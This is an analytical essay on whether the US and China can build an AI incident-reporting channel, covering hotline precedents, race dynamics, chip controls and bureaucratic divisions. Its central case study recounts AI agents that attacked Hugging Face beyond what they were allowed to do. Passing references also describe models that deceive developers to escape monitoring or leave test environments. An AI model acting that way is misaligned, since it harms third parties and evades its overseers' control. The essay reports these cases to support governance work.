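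Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Beijing then cancelled talks between theatre commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on maritime safety, and suspended cooperation on climate, drugs and several other subjects. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart that day, and Beijing declined. Its defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

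*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing body on AI modelled on the US–China maritime meetings, which rest on a 1998 agreement. The body would write shared definitions, exchange routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. This work is sensible in quiet years. But the maritime meetings did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, after a 20-month break over Taiwan. An AI body that stopped meeting in the same way would not be much help in a crisis.

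Relations are better now. The two militaries discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 and maritime safety in Shanghai later that month, as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported. Beijing revealed a memorandum on preventing accidents after the September summit, but the two sides have still not finished it. Progress had been slow partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

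An AI channel might be less exposed to such quarrels. Beijing has tended to treat military channels as something the United States must earn, partly because it does not want American crews patrolling near its coast to feel safer. It has no comparable reason to refuse news of a runaway AI agent that could reach Chinese networks. Elmgren and Koh point out that Xi has named loss of control of technology as a concern, and that China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. They would have civilians run the channel, since military contacts are usually the first to be disrupted when relations worsen.

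But the channel's link to the trade talks exposes it to disputes over unrelated issues. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that some earlier efforts were derailed by such issues and others turned into an airing of grievances.

### The cyber agreement of 2015

The closest test so far is a set of non-binding promises that Barack Obama and Xi made in Washington on 25 September 2015. They agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover spying for national security. The two governments also promised timely replies to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, a ministerial dialogue twice a year, and a hotline for problems with those requests.

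Chinese intrusions fell sharply. FireEye, an American security company, tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or in China's interests. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), it counted about 60 network compromises by these groups in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016.

It is doubtful how much of the decline the agreement caused. By FireEye's count, the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. FireEye also credited Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure, which included criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. In the weeks before the summit, Obama's officials had signalled that they were preparing sanctions. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, and some groups may simply have become more careful.

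The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said China was well outside the terms of the agreement. A month later American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and their customers, and several US allies joined in accusing China of breaking its word. Beijing denied the accusations. By then the trade war had begun, and Washington had fewer penalties left to threaten.

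The 2015 agreement called for China to give up profitable hacking, whereas an AI channel would only call for both governments to report incidents, so they would have less reason to cheat. But cheating would be much harder to detect. Victims of hacking could report intrusions to companies like FireEye, while silence on an AI channel could mean either that nothing had happened or that a government had not reported it.

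### The Hugging Face attack, day by day

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Suppose the channel had already existed. Washington could then have warned Beijing at these points:

| Date | Event | Possible warning |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | None, unless one of the companies had noticed and told the government |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | An intrusion of unknown origin, which Beijing could read about anyway |
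| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents | The first warning that could name the cause |
| 23 July | End of a 72-hour reporting period, if OpenAI had been under one | The latest date on which the government would have known |

No useful warning was therefore possible until a week after the attack had ended, too late to prevent anything at Hugging Face. But Beijing could still have learned from it what to look for in its own networks, and whether the intruders had tampered with the models that Chinese developers publish on the site.

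The case would be harder if the same agents had broken into a Chinese cloud company on 11 July. Chinese investigators might have traced the attack to American servers within days, while nobody in Washington knew where it came from until 20 July. A channel that carried only warnings would have gone unused for those nine days, when the risk of a misunderstanding was greatest. Beijing would need a way to ask whether an attack was American, and Washington would need a way to put that question to every large developer the same day. OpenAI might then have found its agents sooner. The Accidents Agreement of 1971 had something similar, requiring each side to report objects it could not identify as well as its own accidents.

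Everything after 20 July depends on a company telling its government. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents. Two bills on the subject have stalled in Congress. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but not to notifying a regulator. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report incidents, but it can't require anyone to use them.

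State laws fill part of the gap. California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", including theft of model weights and loss of control, and New York's RAISE Act gives developers about 72 hours to report, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. The New York law doesn't take effect until January 2027. California's normally allows 15 days, which would have given OpenAI until 4 August to report the attack. It counts a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, so lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI had to report the attack at all. Neither law requires state officials to inform the US or Chinese government.

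China's government would probably hear of an incident sooner, because rules that took effect in November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a significant cybersecurity incident. It is less clear whether the report would reach people who could understand it. Lee and Hedlin describe oversight of AI as divided among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry and science ministries, the planning commission and other bodies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of the best specialists work at private institutes that cannot demand a company's internal records.

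The breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows how long it can take for a government to learn of an incident. The breach happened on 18 June 2026. The company involved learned of it in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. The 48-hour limit in *Incident reporting* runs from the incident itself, so it would have expired on 20 June, before the company knew of the breach. A limit of 72 hours from discovery would have produced a report by 3 September at the latest, a week earlier than the actual one. Only better monitoring by the developers could shorten the weeks in which the breach went unnoticed.

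A US–China channel would not have helped Australia anyway, because Australia would not be a party to it. The United States would have to warn its allies separately.

### What a warning could give away

The most practical objection is that a warning reveals weak points to a rival. If an American agent broke into a bank through an unknown flaw in common software, an honest description might let Chinese hackers use the flaw elsewhere. The fear is reasonable, because since 2021 Chinese regulations have required makers of network products to report such flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and American researchers believe that Chinese intelligence services see the reports. Beijing has the same worry about Washington, because the US National Security Agency also keeps some flaws secret for its own use.

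A warning can leave out the software flaw, and technical details could follow once the manufacturer had fixed it. The warning could give the time of the incident, the type of target, the internet addresses the agents worked from, whether they are still active, and a number to call. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) finds that exchanges on non-technical subjects, such as definitions of dangerous behaviour, carry less risk of helping Chinese AI development. But a warning that omits the flaw helps defenders less, and in the first hours they may need to know about the flaw more than anything else.

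The two governments could begin with cases in which neither has much to hide. For example, a warning that criminals have stolen a model would embarrass the company that lost it more than it would weaken the country. CISS, Tsinghua's centre for international security, considers misuse by non-state groups the most promising area for early cooperation and suggests starting with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse.

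Beijing might also not believe a warning. If agents on American servers had damaged a Chinese power company, a message calling it an accident would sound like an excuse. Johnson's message in 1967 was easier to believe because Soviet crews could watch the aircraft. Chinese engineers could make a similar but weaker check after an AI incident if the message listed the addresses the agents used and the minute the developer shut them down. If their own records showed the traffic from those addresses stopping at the stated time, the explanation would be more plausible. The match would still not show that the damage was accidental, since the American company could have controlled the agents from the start.

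A government could still use the channel as cover, by attacking on purpose and then reporting an accident. Elmgren and Koh would exclude attacks that investigators attribute to a state, and would not use the channel to decide who is to blame. The exclusion does not help much in the first days, when nobody knows who was responsible. But governments that hack each other can already deny responsibility, and usually do. Staying silent would be much better cover, because by sending a false report a government would admit that the attack came from its own country and invite questions about which company and model were involved.

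The same two researchers want the channel to be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments, because that makes it easier to agree on. The Soviet precedents suggest that this would also make it less reliable. The launch notices that Russia still sends are a legal obligation with a fixed deadline, while the Chinese hotlines depended on someone choosing to answer. A binding duty to report a few unmistakable events, such as an agent that leaves its test environment and enters a computer in the other country, would be more reliable than a voluntary invitation to report anything serious. Washington could accept such a duty only after it had required American developers to report those events to it.

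## Why have leaders' talks produced so few concrete commitments?

A duty to report serious incidents would place little burden on Washington and Beijing, yet their presidents have not agreed to one in three years of talks. Trump and Xi have been more specific about trade, agreeing on a truce that runs until 10 January 2027 and a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, The Straits Times reported. Since leaders' meetings can produce dates and figures, the vagueness on AI must come from the subject itself or from how the two governments handle it.

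### The incentive to race

Suppose two countries can each either restrain their AI developers or let them race. The table gives illustrative scores for both countries under each outcome, with country A's first. Higher scores are better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and score 1, although both would score 3 if they held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Talking does not solve it, because a promise to hold back does not change the scores.

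Now suppose both leaders believe that advanced AI is dangerous even to the winner, so that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4. A's best choice then depends on what it expects B to do. If B restrains with probability *p*, A can expect 3*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so A does better by restraining when *p* is above 50%. Talks could then matter a great deal, since a meeting that raised each leader's estimate of the other's chance of restraint from 40% to 60% would change both decisions. But a leader who expects the other to race should still race.

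The danger lowers only the lone winner's score, although A would also suffer from a disaster that B caused. Taking a point off A's score in both outcomes where B races leaves the threshold at 50%. A then gets 0 if both race and −1 if it restrains alone, so restraint scores at least as well as racing when 4*p* − 1 is at least 2*p*.

Inspection can make restraint the better choice even if neither leader believes in the danger. In the table, if A promises restraint and then cheats, it scores 4 as long as B doesn't find out. If B does find out, it starts racing too, and A scores only 1. When the chance of detection is *d*, cheating scores 4 − 3*d* on average, while keeping the promise scores 3. A therefore gains nothing by cheating if the chance of detection is at least one-third.

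A one-third chance of detection is enough only if B catches A early enough to take away the whole gain. That chance sounds easy to reach, at least for the largest computing clusters, but the required chance rises if A keeps some of its head start. If the head start were still worth 2 after B caught A, detection would have to be at least 50% likely. If it were worth 3, only certain detection would deter A. How quickly inspectors find a hidden training run therefore matters as much as whether they find it.

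For most of 2026, Trump talked as if the scores in the table were right. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that in September he told Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, that the United States had to beat China and that fears of AI taking over were a "hoax". A president who believes this has no reason to restrain anyone, and neither country has accepted a cap or a halt. The game is also consistent with the Lima statement of 2024, because neither government wanted to let AI launch its nuclear weapons in the first place.

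The wish to win a race does less to explain the delay over the incident channel. A government keeps its lead when it reports an accident, so it has little competitive reason to leave the word "incident" undefined for more than two months.

### What the game leaves out

Unlike the two players in the table, the United States and China are not equals. The United States has better models and roughly 16 times China's computing power. A joint pause would preserve that lead, so it would be worth more to Washington than to Beijing. Private companies also do most of the racing, and other countries could join the race. Governments can choose again every few months, so each could hold back a little, watch what the other does and then decide whether to go further, which is safer than making a single all-or-nothing promise.

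The scores are beliefs, and people try to change them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology executives promoted the idea of a race with China, including in newspaper advertisements. One of them, Alexandr Wang, told Trump at the start of his second term that "America Must Win the AI War". VOA reported that on 22 November 2026 Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people could lose control of superintelligence. If other executives change their minds too, the White House may hear less about the rewards of winning.

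The two countries may have different goals for AI. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that a few American entrepreneurs are building for a hypothetical moment when machine-led growth becomes uncontrollable. If Beijing cares more about using AI throughout its economy, a limit on the largest training runs might harm it less than the table implies. But Chinese companies are also trying to build frontier models, so the difference is one of emphasis.

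### Why governments prefer shallow agreements

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states keep most of their treaties because many treaties demand little that the parties would not have done anyway. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it moves governments from what they would otherwise have done. Deeper agreements make cheating more tempting, so they need stronger punishments, and governments that cannot punish each other tend to settle for shallow ones.

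The "Carolina Principles" seem to be an example of this. At a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina on 1 September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asked countries to avoid writing entirely new regulations for AI and to make rules only for "novel" situations. According to The Indian Express' *US urges G20 to adopt lighter AI regulation*, he told reporters that China had signed but did not give them the text. Three weeks later, China's ambassador told the Security Council that his government supported stronger regulation. If China did sign, its policy does not seem to have changed.

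*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (James Fearon, 1998) examines the stage when governments are still negotiating the terms of a deal. A long future makes a deal easier to enforce, because a cheater has more to lose. But Fearon argued that it also makes the deal harder to reach, because each side has good reason to hold out for better terms when they will last for decades.

A lasting cap on compute would have this problem. Freezing each country's total AI computing power at its present level, for example, would preserve the United States' advantage of about 16 to 1 for as long as the freeze lasted, so China would hold out for a larger share or wait until Huawei could make more chips. A six-month freeze would provoke less bargaining, but it would hardly justify the inspections. Neither government is known to have proposed a cap to the other, so Fearon's argument applies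 more to future negotiations than to the failure to start any.

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes international negotiation as a game on two levels. A leader bargains with foreign governments and also with the people at home whose approval the deal needs. The leader's "win-set" is the set of deals those people would accept, and an agreement is possible only where the two leaders' win-sets overlap. A small win-set can be useful in bargaining, since a president can say that Congress would never agree to more, but it also makes a deal less likely.

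Trump promised "joint guardrails" after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, but rules for companies would probably need a statute, and Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reported. Democrats have also signalled that they will push for stricter controls on advanced chips, William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times. The new Congress may therefore accept stronger safety rules than the old one but leave Trump with fewer chips to offer Xi in return. That would make it easier to reach a deal limited to safety rules, but much harder to reach one that traded chips for safety commitments.

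### The American objection to global governance

The Trump administration also opposes international rules on principle. Its fullest statement came at the New Delhi summit in February, where Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, said: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that rules must be local because they should suit the needs of particular people. He also argued that policies built around speculative risks protect established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy, and that central control in the name of safety could turn into tyranny. He compared AI to nuclear power, whose promise he thinks the world abandoned for decades.

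Some of this is reasonable. Expensive safety rules are easier for Google to follow than for a start-up in Nairobi, and Kratsios did support rules for particular uses and industries. But national rules cannot do much about an AI agent that runs in one country and damages computers in another. If an agent running in the United States damaged computers in Shanghai, China would have no say in the American rules that applied to it.

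The principle also suits American business. In the same speech, Kratsios promoted a programme to export American AI and said that more than three quarters of the billion people using the leading American platforms lived abroad. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS told The Indian Express that the progress of Chinese open models had made the administration more anxious to keep other countries within the American technology ecosystem. A new international regulator could make that harder. It is hard to tell how much of the doctrine is conviction and how much is trade policy, because both lead to the same position.

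Washington applied the doctrine to the G20 before the ministers met in North Carolina. A White House official said the United States would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, points out that the Americans wanted to prevent members from creating institutions that could write rules, rather than propose rules they preferred. Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and safety. That same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which watches for dangers to the world's banks and markets, called AI-driven cyber risk the most immediate threat to financial stability.

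The G20 leaders' 2025 declaration in Johannesburg treated AI as something for countries to govern together, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, but the United States did not attend the summit and declined to join the declaration. The G20 cannot compel countries to comply, so its declarations are soft law at most.

American doctrine explains much of what has happened at the UN and the summits since January 2025, but not the two years before that, when the Biden administration wanted to talk about AI safety, co-sponsored UN resolutions on AI and still got no obligation from Beijing. The doctrine mainly affects where the United States is willing to negotiate. It does not forbid a deal between two governments, as the incident channel shows.

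### China's support for the UN, and its limits

Beijing's position on global governance is almost the opposite. In October 2023 it supported UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition between countries to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Xi said in July 2026 that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". All three statements appear in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI wants a treaty and chose statements that make one look possible, but the quotations still show that senior officials have taken up the subject.

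The two countries' leaders have not agreed to slow AI development. When American executives called for a slower pace in September, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). On 2 December Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Gao wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding it back. Gao spoke as an adviser, but his view matches the official one.

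There are good reasons to doubt that Beijing's support for UN rules is a firm offer. As long as the United States opposes them, China can call for strong rules without having to follow any. Negotiations among 193 countries would also take years, during which Chinese companies could keep catching up. China's leaders were "acutely concerned" in 2024 about falling further behind the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Despite its support for the UN, China also founded WAICO outside the UN system. In June, Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited all parties to join it (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*).

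In his July speech, Xi said no single nation should dominate AI and objected to the "overstretching" of national security, according to Fortune (2026). This is China's usual objection to American technology controls. The first of his four observations about AI concerned openness and innovation, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). Global governance, as Xi describes it, includes wider access to technology that Washington wants to keep from China.

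But self-interest can make a government serious about safety. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes how China's response to Anthropic's Mythos changed. Officials at first suspected American hype, or an excuse to deny the model to Chinese users. Then they began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, keep China from using them and leave Chinese networks exposed. Lee thinks this worry gives Beijing a real incentive to agree on practices for preventing misuse and communicating in a crisis. Her account helps explain why China dismissed the subject in Geneva in 2024 but accepted an incident channel in 2026.

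A proposal that limited Moonshot and DeepSeek as well as OpenAI would be a better test of Beijing's intentions, but China is not known to have made one.

### Chips and mistrust

In September Dario Amodei asked for slower AI development and tighter controls on exports of advanced AI technology to China, as NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reported. Many Americans see these requests as consistent, because a larger lead would give the United States time to be careful. In Beijing, the request for export controls made the call for a slowdown look like a trick. The state-backed Global Times wrote that Amodei's true aim was to curb Chinese AI through technological barriers, according to Mint.

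In Trump's first term, American controls mostly targeted particular companies and transactions, according to an account from Fudan University. Since October 2022, they have covered whole classes of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Chinese companies responded by renting chips in other countries, mainly in Southeast Asia.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, released a rule on 16 November 2026 to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect on 19 November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that day. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. According to the National Law Review's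 *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts to serve such customers. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need licences too, with an exemption for American companies.

The limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk. So the United States has adopted, without consulting China, a strict, legally binding limit on the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The rule also requires customer checks and record-keeping.

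BIS's justification for the rule may do further damage. BIS now maintains that renting such computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask whether Washington might later reinterpret an AI agreement in the same way.

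The AI commitments that the two governments published in September do not mention chips. CNA noted that Trump's opening remarks and the Chinese readout in Shenzhen did not mention them either. Keeping chips out allows the AI dialogue to continue while the chip dispute gets worse, but it also means that the dialogue cannot address China's main grievance or offer China what it most wants. In Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation raised export controls anyway.

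China might not agree to restraint in exchange for American chips. The Trump administration has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, which is not its best chip, but Beijing has held up purchases. Chinese AI companies want the computing power, while security officials fear dependence on an American supplier, Lee writes in DigiChina. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, spoke in November of a "paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times. Older chips will probably not be enough, and neither party in Congress is likely to approve of offering the newest ones.

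Congress could make matters worse. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that this would probably be "a pretty big red line" for Beijing, which has shown it will retaliate. After Washington extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, China imposed sweeping controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and many electronic parts. Both governments suspended these measures within weeks.

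That episode helps explain why trade deals are more concrete than AI deals. A manufacturer notices within weeks if a shipment of rare earths does not arrive, and each government can quickly hurt the other's industry in return. The truce has lasted because both governments know they would be caught and punished for breaking it. On AI, neither government could be sure of noticing a hidden training run in time, and they have not agreed on what would happen if either found one.

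American accusations of copying add to the mistrust. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' output, a technique called distillation, and Anthropic made similar accusations against Chinese developers in February 2026. Kratsios alluded to the problem in New Delhi when he said American companies recognised "tell-tale signs of American innovation" in rivals' breakthroughs. If Chinese developers do depend heavily on American models, an American slowdown would slow them down too. Unilateral restraint would then put the United States at less of a disadvantage than the game assumes, though people who make the accusation rarely draw that conclusion.

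Mistrust over chips is a good but incomplete explanation for the failure in Geneva, because Beijing accepted the incident channel in September with the controls still in place, and Xi embraced Trump at the airport two days after the new rule came out. The dispute seems to leave room for agreements that require small concessions while making those that require large ones much harder.

### Who can make a deal for Washington?

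The American official who negotiates on AI does not control the agency that would do most of the technical work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads on relations with China, according to Mint, and has promised to exchange methods for testing models. The technical agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the Commerce Department, as does the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reports that Commerce was also competing for influence with Michael Kratsios's White House office, which has no regulatory powers. The White House called the report "fake news".

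Two months later the dispute was public. Bessent complained in November about Commerce's delays in restricting certain chip exports to China. The BIS (2026) announcement of the data-centre rule described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely point out that others wrote their rules, and WilmerHale took the phrase as a sign of a split over whether to issue this one.

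A scandal at Nvidia made the quarrel worse. Mint reported that Jensen Huang resigned that month after confirming a relationship with Alice Huang, a chip executive whom American officials suspect of working for China and are investigating over possible smuggling. Bessent blamed Commerce for failing to blacklist Megaspeed, a company linked to her. The claims about her are only suspicions, and Trump has made light of the one about spying, but the affair has made any concession on chips politically dangerous. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that it had probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety. She said Chinese officials see an internal fight in Washington and "don't really know who they can talk to".

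The administration also began negotiating before it had settled its own policy. By early September, the White House had completed a framework for reviewing some frontier models before release but had not published it, and officials were still debating whether to create a new regulatory body, according to Curi. It is hard to agree with Beijing on what developers must do before releasing a model without first deciding what to require at home.

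### And for Beijing?

Several Chinese officials and agencies could claim to speak for their government on AI. Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who met Bessent in New York, is mainly responsible for trade. Yin Hejun, the science minister, met Kratsios in North Carolina. The Foreign Ministry led the delegation in Geneva, but in October it referred a question about the next round of talks to another department. The Cyberspace Administration writes many of the rules for AI companies.

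CAISI does not have an obvious Chinese counterpart either. The nearest is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), whose leaders include the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its creation a pivotal moment but expect it to face substantial challenges at home. Its members understand the technology and take the dangers seriously, but as an association of experts it cannot order a company to report an incident or hand over a model.

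These divisions have probably slowed progress on the channel since September, because choosing the offices, defining an incident and getting the companies to cooperate involve several departments in each capital. The divisions are a weaker explanation for the lack of deeper commitments. The Biden administration had no comparable public feud, yet it achieved less with Beijing on AI incidents than Trump has.

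### The case for patience

On a more hopeful view, leaders open a channel and make it politically safe for officials to use, and the officials work out the detailed rules later. When the Cold War hotline opened in 1963, neither Washington nor Moscow had a duty to send a warning. They agreed on such a duty for nuclear accidents eight years later. Writing in DigiChina, Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, makes a related argument about the May summit. She regards the new trade and investment boards as its profound but less eye-catching achievement, because regular negotiation could stop either government from suddenly destroying the truce.

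The Board of Trade is the best recent example of the US and China turning a summit promise into a working body. Trump and Xi agreed to it in May, and it first met about six months later, on 13 November. But it has not yet achieved much. Before the Shenzhen summit the tariff cuts were still unfinished, and the first accounts of the meeting gave no starting date for them, according to The Straits Times. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told the newspaper that summits were unlikely to bring any substantive change in the relationship.

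At the same pace, the incident channel would be working by late March 2027. By then, the two governments should have named the offices that will send and receive warnings, written down what counts as an incident, and exchanged at least one test message. CAISI and a named Chinese institute should have met to compare tests. Washington should also have begun requiring reports from developers.

The most convincing evidence that the channel works would come from a period of bad relations. Yang expects a more "tit-for-tat" relationship once the new Congress meets in January, CNA reported, and the trade truce expires on the 10th. If the two offices still answered each other's messages after Congress passed the MATCH Act or China restricted rare earths again, that would show the channel no longer depended on how well the presidents were getting on. It would have failed in the conditions it was meant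 for if Beijing stopped answering, as it did on the military lines after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.
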